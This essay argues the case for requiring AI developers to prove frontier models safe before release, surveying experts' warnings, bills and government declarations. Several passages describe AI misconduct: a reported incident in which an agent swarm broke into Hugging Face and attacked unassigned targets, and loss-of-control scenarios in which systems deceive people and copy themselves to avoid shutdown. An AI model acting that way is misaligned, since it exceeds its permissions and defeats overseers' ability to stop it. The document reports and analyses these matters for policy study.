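# Acknowledged security risks from advanced AI and the case for requiring proof of safety before release

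## What does the argument for proof of safety claim?

Affirmative safety is the principle that the developers of a high-risk AI system must show that its risks are acceptably low, rather than others having to show that it is dangerous. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues argued for this principle in *Affirmative safety* (2024), and the demand has since appeared in bills before the US Congress. "Proof" in this debate mostly means evidence that meets a stated standard, as it does in a courtroom. Some researchers also hope for mathematical guarantees, but the argument does not depend on them.

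### Frontier models and the stages at which a rule can apply

The argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models by having computers process enormous amounts of text and other data and adjust the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine how it responds. The same model can draft a contract, write software or explain a laboratory procedure, so nobody can list all its uses in advance. This makes its safety harder to judge than that of a crib or a brake pad.

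"Most capable of its time" is too vague for a statute, so lawmakers often define the models a law covers by the computing power used to train them, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to what a model can do. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A federal bill that would ban superintelligent AI sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

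A rule can apply at several points in a model's life. Before training, a developer might have to notify the government, submit a risk assessment or wait for permission. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) presents these as successive steps, and compares waiting for permission with the approval that regulators already require for rocket launches and certain biological experiments. During training, officials can set the requirements for release. Under the scheme in *Certified Safe* (2024), they first approve a plan for the training run, then write these requirements while the run is under way, and the developer designs experiments to meet them.

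Internal use begins when the company's own staff start using the model in their work, whether or not the company later releases it. Release means making the model available outside the company, to the public or to selected customers. After release, the developer can monitor for problems, report incidents and withdraw a model that it hosts itself, but it cannot withdraw an open-weight model, because anyone can download and keep the trained parameters.

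The stage at which a rule applies determines which accidents it can cover. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The break-in began during a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. Two days after the disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems. But the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and only incidents outside structured testing, according to *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

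### Misuse and loss of control

The argument concerns two broad kinds of harm. One is misuse, in which a person uses a model to help cause deliberate damage, for instance with a biological weapon or an attack on a computer network. Researchers use the term uplift for how much the model improves that person's ability to do harm. A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as carry out a network attack. The relevant measure for policy is often marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what a search engine or another existing tool already allows, because blocking the model leaves those tools available.

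Loss of control is a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. It can happen without a malicious user. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, treats it separately from misuse in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that misuse depends on the safeguards developers put in place and how they test them, while loss of control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back. The two risks also call for different evidence, because a filter on customers' requests can reduce misuse but does nothing about a model that misbehaves inside the company before it has any customers.

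### Approval, disclosure, liability and bans

Under an approval requirement, a developer may not build or release a system until an authority accepts the evidence that it is safe. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime. Under a disclosure requirement, the developer must publish or report its tests and safety plans but can release the system without permission. The RAISE Act and SB 53, California's frontier AI law, work this way. Liability makes the developer pay for damage after it happens, and that prospect is supposed to encourage care. A ban forbids a whole class of systems, whatever the evidence about any one of them. The proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields.

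Lawmakers can combine these. Amodei wants authorities to be able to block unsafe models, and he also wants existing liability to remain, so that a company that obeyed every AI rule would still owe damages for harm caused by its carelessness, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

If the authority does nothing, a model stays unreleased under an approval requirement but can be released under a mere power to block. A draft bill that Anthropic shared with members of Congress in the autumn of 2026 gave the government only a power to block. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, explains that the government would have had to ask a federal judge to stop a model, and only if it could foresee a disaster in the near future that would cause more than $1 billion in damage or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt.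 The bill therefore put the burden of proof on the government, whereas affirmative safety puts it on the developer. Safety advocates protested that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

Some proposals fall in between. The American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model before release, with a possible 30-day extension. If the agency misses its deadline, the developer may release the model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

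### The argument in four premises

Written out, the case for requiring proof runs as follows.

1. Severe harms from frontier models are plausible.
2. Some of these harms could not be reversed, or paid for, afterwards.
3. Developers know more about the risk than the public does, and bear less of it.
4. Developers can produce evidence that separates safe systems from unsafe ones.

Therefore, developers should show that a high-risk system is safe before they build or release it.

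Different evidence bears on each premise. The evidence that severe harm is plausible comes from capability evaluations, experiments that compare people working with and without a model's help, and records of incidents. *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and entered outside databases without permission, and describes such risks as hypothetical until recently. Baker Botts found no case of damage over $1 billion or widespread deaths in leading AI companies' incident reports. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) reserves the word "catastrophic" for even larger harms, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The first premise therefore extrapolates from small harms to large ones that have not yet happened, which is enough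 to call severe harm plausible but not to estimate its probability.

Epidemiologists and the engineers who restore damaged networks can partly answer whether a harm could be reversed, but whether anyone could pay for it is a question of accounting. The RAISE Act treats a developer as large once its annual revenue, including affiliates, passes $500 million, and a firm of that size could not pay for hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The premise covers only "some" harms. Where a solvent company has leaked data or disrupted a service, a court can order compensation, so the case for prior approval is weaker.

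The third premise needs evidence about access and incentives. Outsiders could not have examined the unreleased model behind the Hugging Face break-in. Some government bodies do test frontier models under voluntary agreements, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though the older initials remain in use. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, and has stopped publishing its research, as the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). On incentives, a developer collects the revenue from a release, but most victims of an engineered epidemic would not be the developer's shareholders or customers.

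Yet someone could accept the third premise, about the knowledge gap, and support requiring disclosure rather than proof of safety. GovAI accepts that frontier companies hold much of the relevant expertise, and describes how SB 53 builds on this by having companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check their claims.

One way to check the fourth premise, which concerns the tests, would be to run them on systems with known faults and count the ones they miss. Developers would usually present the results in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case needs a target, which a regulator can set as a risk threshold, the highest probability of a stated harm that it would accept. In an illustration by Buhl and colleagues, a system poses unacceptable risk if its yearly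 chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is one in ten million or higher. Nobody can observe a rate that low in a product a few months old, so the evidence has to be indirect. Buhl and colleagues favour safety cases but concede that nobody yet knows how to give reliable assurance for future systems with more dangerous capabilities.

If the fourth premise is false, a strict regulator would approve nothing, making the requirement in effect a ban, while a lax one would approve everything and mislead the public with its certificates. People who agree about the danger can still disagree about requiring approval because some of them doubt that an adequate test exists.

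The four premises establish that checking first could prevent serious harm, but they leave out a judgment the conclusion also requires, that the harm prevented outweighs the benefits delayed. Those benefits might include medical research done with a model's help.

### What acknowledgement adds

Many advocates of regulation start from the warnings of the people building frontier models, who call them dangerous. Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, as the Associated Press noted in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) wrote that experts and executives are clearly warning of serious threats and that Congress must heed them.

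Such statements deserve some weight because company heads can see unreleased models and internal test results. Some also speak against their own interest, since a firm that calls its product dangerous invites regulation and may frighten customers. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) reports Amodei's warning that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves.

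But an acknowledgement such as "one in four" is testimony about what an informed person believes. No experiment produced the number, so a sceptic can't check it the way they could rerun a capability evaluation, or at least inspect its method. More signatures on a joint statement add less evidence than one might expect, because the signatories have often read the same papers and listened to each other.

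The role of self-interest is also hard to judge. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Amodei has to believe care and competence can bring the risks down to an acceptable level, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of building frontier models while setting an example for its rivals. If that is right, Amodei's admission of danger, which bears on the first premise, deserves more credit than his assurance that the right choices can make the danger very small. The assurance is much closer to the fourth premise, where his company has a stake in the answer.

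A warning of catastrophe leaves the other premises open: whether victims could recover their losses, whether outsiders could learn what the developer knows, and whether any test can tell a safe model from an unsafe one. Schiff offers some support for the third premise by citing social media, where in his view Congress failed by letting companies regulate themselves. This argument rests on history and does not depend on any executive's warning.

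### Acknowledged risks without an approval requirement

Governments have acknowledged the risks too, including 28 countries in the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, but many have not adopted an approval requirement. The United States is the most striking case because so many of the leading developers work there. Tech Policy Press noted in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that some officials had likened their plans for AI oversight to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines before sale. Instead, the order President Trump signed in June 2026 set up voluntary government access to models. It disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). In December the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, wrote in its *AI Threat Prevention Act* that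 no federal law requires developers even to evaluate a model's risks before release.

Part of the explanation is what GovAI calls an evidence dilemma. A government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for firm evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. Disclosure laws are meant to produce that evidence before governments adopt stricter rules. Some opponents of stricter rules also fear that slowing American developers would weaken the country's competitive position.

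The federal government has been more involved than the June order suggests. Later that month Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let companies and agencies use Mythos, an Anthropic model that the government had blocked, after he "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place", as Zimmermann reported in *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block* (2026). In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was dictating who could have access to the newest models, but a White House official denied that it gives approvals, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). By October the administration had still not published its framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered, as Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).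 Developers may well have to satisfy federal officials before a release, but the public cannot see what they must show.

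## Which dangers have AI experts and company heads acknowledged?

Since 2023, researchers and company heads have signed a series of public warnings about advanced AI. Most of the warnings say that people could misuse it to cause mass harm, or could lose control of it altogether. They differ on the remedy, and the best-known statement doesn't propose one.

### The first warnings, 2023 and 2024

On May 30, 2023, the signatories of the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by that day, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for research that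 underlies today's AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of three leading developers, also signed. *Statement on AI Extinction* pointed out at the time that Meta's executives had not. The centre, a non-profit, kept the text short to make it easier for people to voice their worry and see who shared it, so the statement does not explain how AI might cause extinction or what governments should do.

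*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) warns of large-scale social harm, malicious use and an irreversible loss of human control. The 25 co-authors first circulated it in 2023, and *Science* published it in May 2024. The loss of control could begin in training, because the reward signal captures developers' aims imperfectly and a system may learn to pursue something else. If it were capable enough, it could then win people's trust, acquire money and copy itself to servers around the world to avoid being switched off. People might also hand over control themselves, because a company or army that pays staff to check its AI's decisions could lose to a rival that doesn't.

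Bengio and colleagues don't think testing alone can show whether a model is safe. A test can reveal a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, since a model that fails a task in a test may manage it under slightly different conditions or after further training. They therefore want frontier developers to carry the burden of proof and write safety cases, as makers of aircraft and medical devices do. For exceptionally capable future systems, such as ones that could evade human control, they write that governments "must be prepared to license their development" and to halt it if necessary, so governments should acquire the power to license now, though they might use it only later.

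A group of Chinese and Western scientists reached a similar position through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that began in England in October 2023. Bengio asked developers there to "demonstrate the safety of their approach before training and deploying" a system. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, agreed: "if they cannot do that, they cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." Both remarks appear in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*.

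The participants drew up red lines in Beijing in March 2024, then met in Venice that September to work out how to enforce them, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, they wrote that developers must show their national authorities that the systems they develop or deploy will not cross those lines. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* records that Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, another Turing Award winner, signed all three of these early statements.

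### Red lines, a ban and a brake, 2025 and 2026

Campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* on September 22, 2025, during the UN General Assembly. More than 300 prominent figures have signed it, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security. They warn of engineered pandemics, large-scale manipulation, mass unemployment and growing difficulty in keeping AI under human control. They want governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no developer may cross, but leave scientists and diplomats to decide what those limits should be. The organisers' examples include a ban on AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without human authorisation.

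The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* followed a month later. It defines superintelligence as AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The signatories want to prohibit its development until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports it. They fear harms ranging from economic obsolescence and the loss of civil liberties to human extinction. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports that the signatories include Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

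On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, 1,134 employees of leading AI developers published a letter entitled *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They did not yet ask for a slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the letter and said that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

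Amodei's position changed considerably in 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published that June, he explained why Anthropic had until then asked only for transparency. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew quite how the risks would appear or how to test for them, so an early law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. By June he thought the risks were "clearly here". He proposed that outside examiners test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. He based the proposal on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft in the United States.

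In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) went further and argued that companies must slow down, because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and because, in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside each company, then coordinating among democracies and eventually with authoritarian governments. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reported that Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators too, while Elon Musk, the head of xAI, wrote only "Dario is right". The same month,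 Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and others published a paper on an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems would build better successors at an ever faster rate.

By the end of November, Amodei wanted the law to require a risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and to set safety thresholds the company must meet before advancing its models further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists these proposals alongside the objections of critics who want a ban. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

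### Which statements ask for proof?

| Statement | Main request | Must developers show safety first? |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | Treat extinction risk as a global priority | No |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2023–2024 | Safety cases, and readiness to license | Yes |
| IDAIS in Venice, September 2024 | Evidence that systems will not cross red lines | Yes, for development and deployment |
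| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, September 2025 | An international agreement by the end of 2026 | Not in the call itself |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | A ban on superintelligence until scientists and the public are satisfied | In effect, but only for superintelligence |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Tools for slowing automated AI development | No |
| Amodei, June to November 2026 | Outside tests, a power to block models, safety thresholds | Partly |

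The clearest demands for proof come mostly from academics. Company heads and employees signed in the largest numbers when the text committed them to the least, which is unsurprising, since each added demand gives someone a reason not to sign. In their answers to common questions, the organisers of the red lines campaign do suggest that national regulators should license advanced systems, but they warn that not every signatory may agree.

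Campaigners sometimes blur the difference between acknowledging a risk and endorsing a particular policy. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) cites the extinction statement and the company heads who signed it, then argues that developers should present affirmative evidence of safety before they build a powerful system. Altman and Hassabis did not endorse that argument by signing a sentence about global priorities, though the argument may be sound.

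### What surveys of researchers add

People who sign a public letter have selected themselves, so even a long list of names is weak evidence of what the rest of the field thinks. Surveys are somewhat better evidence. In late 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. It received 2,778 responses, from about 15 percent of those invited. Worried researchers may have been more likely to reply, or busy sceptics less likely, and the response rate alone cannot show how much this skewed the results.

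One survey question asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5 percent. When the question specified people's inability to control AI as the cause, the median was 10 percent, even though the broader question already covered that outcome. Different respondents answered the two versions, so individuals may have been consistent, but the gap shows that these estimates are rough. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

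Amodei's one in four is well above the typical researcher's answer, but the two figures describe different events. A future that goes "really, really badly" could include a lasting dictatorship or a terrible war that humanity survives. Miotti records that in 2023 Amodei put the chance of a "civilization-scale catastrophe", a third kind of event, at 10 to 25 percent. Russell recently compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, according to the Associated Press, though he presumably meant the recklessness more than the one-in-six odds. The survey predates the agents and break-ins of 2026, so researchers might answer differently today.

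### How much weight can the testimony bear?

The seven statements in the table are not fully independent, since Hinton alone signed or co-wrote five of them. Not all the signatures come from experts, either. The superintelligence statement had 71,390 signatures by July 2026, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, and this total is evidence more of public concern than of technical judgment. The Center for AI Safety confirmed its signatories by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, which rules out forged names but not self-selection.

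The vague wording of these statements matters more. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent and one who puts it at 50 percent could both honestly sign the one-sentence 2023 statement. The employees' letter describes slowing down as something society "may" need. The signatures show that many informed people take the danger seriously, but nobody can infer from them the probability a regulator would need to set a risk threshold.

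People have suspected companies of profiting from alarm since the first statements appeared. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the possibility of a marketing ploy on the day the extinction statement was published. Warning that a product could endanger humanity may attract customers and investors by making the product seem powerful. Anthropic had already filed confidential draft papers for its stock market listing when Amodei published his September essay, and his November essay appeared less than two weeks after the listing. Anthropic's shares rose 5 percent on the day the November essay appeared, according to the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол*, though other news may have moved them.

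Regulation can also protect the firms that already lead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports an objection from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, that regulation lets incumbents with armies of lawyers write the rules and then shut out competitors. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts a geopolitical version of this charge, in which China's state-run Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Le Pogam's objection has some force against rules that require costly paperwork. But a rule that applied only above a high computing threshold would mainly burden Anthropic and its closest rivals, and would spare most start-ups that build products on other companies' models.

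Actions that put a company at a competitive disadvantage are better evidence of sincerity than essays. Anthropic says it has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (the work of making a model's goals match its developers' intentions). A company interested only in publicity would be unlikely to accept such a delay in a close race. But Anthropic and OpenAI both kept releasing their most advanced models after calling for slower progress.

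Many signatories have no AI company to protect, which is the best reply to the charge of self-interest. Hinton left Google to speak about the risks. Yao and his Chinese colleagues gain nothing from a rule that favours Anthropic. *Managing extreme AI risks* has 25 co-authors, most of whom worked at universities, although a few declared ties to industry. Jeff Clune advises Google DeepMind, and Anca Dragan joined it after the paper was written. Academics have interests too, and the same paper calls on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, a field in which several of the co-authors work. But academics who want grants have different interests from companies that want customers, so it would be odd if both had invented the same danger.

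There is little evidence of how accurate such warnings have been. According to Miotti, Amodei told the US Senate in 2023 that systems enabling many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks would probably exist within two to three years. In June 2026, with that period almost over, Amodei wrote that biological risks "may soon follow" those in cybersecurity, which suggests that his forecast was running late. His September warning about a botnet also has a deadline, September 2027. Most of the other statements make no checkable prediction.

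### The dissenters

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and for years led AI research at Meta. In October 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that talk of AI as an existential threat was "complete B.S." He argues that language models handle words fluently but lack lasting memory, the ability to plan and an understanding of the physical world, so making them bigger will not produce a mind that can outwit humanity. If he is right, the more extreme scenarios for loss of control are much further off. His argument applies less to misuse, because a model needn't understand the physical world to find a flaw in a bank's software. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also did something their operators had not intended, whether or not they were intelligent in LeCun's sense.

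Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of past fires, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. Extinction by AI has neither a record of similar events nor a tested theory behind it, so forecasters rely on intuition, and averaging thousands of intuitions does not produce a measurement. This objection applies to both Amodei's one in four and the survey's 5 percent, but it does not show that the danger is absent. A legislator who ignores all such estimates still has to decide whether to act, and leaving the law as it is also depends on a judgment about the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor have since developed their view of AI as a "normal technology", which leads them to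 favor resilience over prior restraint.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, has long argued that language models are unreliable and that scaling them up will not lead to general intelligence. In May 2023 he told the Senate that he wanted a safety review before wide release, like the one for medicines, and in 2025 he signed the call for red lines. Unreliable software is dangerous when millions of people trust it, so a person can doubt every forecast of superintelligence and still want developers to prove their systems safe.

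## Which dangers have governments acknowledged?

Governments have acknowledged most of the dangers that worry scientists and company heads, but the documents vary widely in how much they commit governments to. A government that signs a summit declaration endorses its wording but takes on no legal duty. Commissioning a scientific report commits a government to even less, because the report usually carries a disclaimer that governments may not agree with it. A threat assessment or an executive order states the government's own view, and officials may have to act on it.

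### Summit declarations

The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 has the most alarming wording of any summit text. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to it. According to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" in the most capable models. The harm might come from misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

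The countries that signed the declaration promised little in response. They wrote that developers of unusually powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged those developers to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. The countries agreed to cooperate on research and meet again, and noted that their national approaches might differ. None committed to stopping an unsafe release, and the declaration doesn't mention chemical weapons or concentration of power.

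Ministers from 27 countries and the EU, meeting in Seoul in May 2024, described two capabilities that could make a model a severe risk. It might "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons, or it might "evade human oversight" by getting around safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces their statement alongside a vaguer declaration signed the day before by the leaders of ten countries and the EU. The ministers' wording is more useful for drafting rules because evaluators can test for a stated capability but not for "catastrophic harm". The ministers also planned to identify thresholds above which the risk would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals by the next summit.

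The ministers' statement does not list cyberattacks among the severe risks, although the Bletchley signatories had singled them out. The ministers recognised a role in managing the risks of "commercially or publicly available" models, a phrase that seems to leave out models a company uses only internally, such as the unreleased one behind the Hugging Face break-in. China signed neither of the Seoul texts.

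The Paris summit of February 2025 produced no thresholds. According to Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), the summit's statement dealt with openness, sustainability and the gap between rich and poor countries, and covered only civil uses of AI. Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union signed it, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused, Business Standard (2025) reported. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", as quoted by Axios (2025). British officials, by contrast, thought the statement did too little to address national security and didn't explain how global governance would work in practice. A government's refusal to sign can therefore mean that it found the text too cautious about AI or not cautious enough.

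In New Delhi a year later, 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States, China and the United Kingdom, endorsed a declaration that Fortune (2026) described as nonbinding. Vikaspedia, an Indian government portal, later put the total at 91. The declaration's themes include wider access to AI resources, economic growth, science and training, according to *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026). The pillar on secure and trusted systems, one of seven, comes closest to the dangers agreed at Bletchley.

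Governments, like the company heads, signed in the largest numbers when the text committed them to the least. The hosts' priorities also explain some of the change, since India wanted a summit about development. Lawfare found a similar shift in the statements of the G7, a group of large, wealthy democracies, where safety concerns grew for a time before giving way to messages about prosperity. G7 leaders were still interested in frontier models, and in the summer of 2026 they invited executives from the companies that build these models to join them at Évian in France (Brookings, 2026).

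### Scientific reports without government endorsement

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a regular review of the science, the International AI Safety Report. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published its second edition that February, with guidance from more than 100 experts. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India, the EU and the UK, nominated members of its advisory panel. The United States backed the first edition but not the second. Bengio confirmed that American officials commented on drafts and then declined to have their country listed as a backer.

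The report has no legal force. According to its disclaimer, it doesn't necessarily represent the views of its chair or of the governments that supported it. The advisory panel gave "technical feedback only", and the report contains no specific policy recommendations. By contrast, government delegates approve the summaries of Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports line by line. This lets governments weaken the findings, but it also makes the findings harder for them to disown. The AI report is often described as "backed by 30 countries", which mostly means that those countries nominated reviewers.

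The report covers eight risks in three groups:

- **Malicious use:** AI-generated content and criminal activity, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
- **Malfunctions:** unreliable systems and loss of control.
- **Systemic risks:** disruption of the labour market and threats to human autonomy, such as people trusting a system's answers without checking them.

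The evidence for these risks is uneven. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-associated attackers are already using AI in their cyber operations. On biological weapons, they report only that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because the developers could not rule out that their models would help novices make such weapons. They judge that current systems lack the capabilities needed to cause a loss of control, though these capabilities are improving. On jobs, they found no effect on overall employment but some signs of weaker demand for young workers in occupations such as writing.

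Some of these judgments may already be out of date. The report uses evidence published before December 2025, so it does not cover the Hugging Face break-in or the models of 2026. It also covers only risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the first edition covered. Concentration of power has no section of its own, although India's technology minister lists it in his foreword among the report's subjects.

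A second scientific body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), takes a wider view. The UN General Assembly created it in 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). She added that her country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, as quoted in the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. Her objection was about who should govern AI, and she did not argue that AI is safe.

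The panel published its preliminary report on July 1, 2026, less than five months after the vote. Its members, two of them American and two Chinese, serve in a personal capacity. No member has to endorse every point, but co-chair Maria Ressa told The National that they included only findings on which they broadly agreed. The report doesn't represent the views of the UN or of any government, and the 117 countries voted for the panel's members before the report was written.

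Its best-known warning comes from Bengio, the other co-chair, who said in a press release from the United Nations (2026) that "science currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Reuters attributed much the same warning to the whole panel, in The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. In the report itself, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI makes the narrower claim that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". It adds that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and weak methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

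The lack of a guarantee is also less alarming than it first appears, because nobody can guarantee that an airliner will never crash either. Regulators let airliners fly because their makers have shown that the risk is very low. Under affirmative safety, AI developers would have to provide the same kind of evidence.

The panel more directly supports the third premise of the argument for requiring proof, that developers know more about the risk than the public does. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the data that companies choose to share. The panel writes that without independent assessments like those for medicines and aircraft, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". It does not recommend an approval requirement, because its mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it.

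The panel is less certain about biological and chemical weapons, which it lists among the gaps in the evidence. Studies show that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop biological agents, but scientists don't know how large the danger is or what conditions could lead to a deliberate pandemic. The General Assembly also barred the panel from studying military uses, so it doesn't cover states' own weapons programmes. Diplomats discuss military AI in separate talks, and SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, considers many of them still exploratory.

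The panel gives much more space to concentration of power and the economy than most summits do. It reports that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15 percent, and warns that such concentration "could enable authoritarian capture". On the economy, cautious economists expect AI to add less than 1 percent to productivity over ten years, while in one scenario of full automation, output rises tenfold as wages fall sharply. The panel has since published a separate brief on AI agents.

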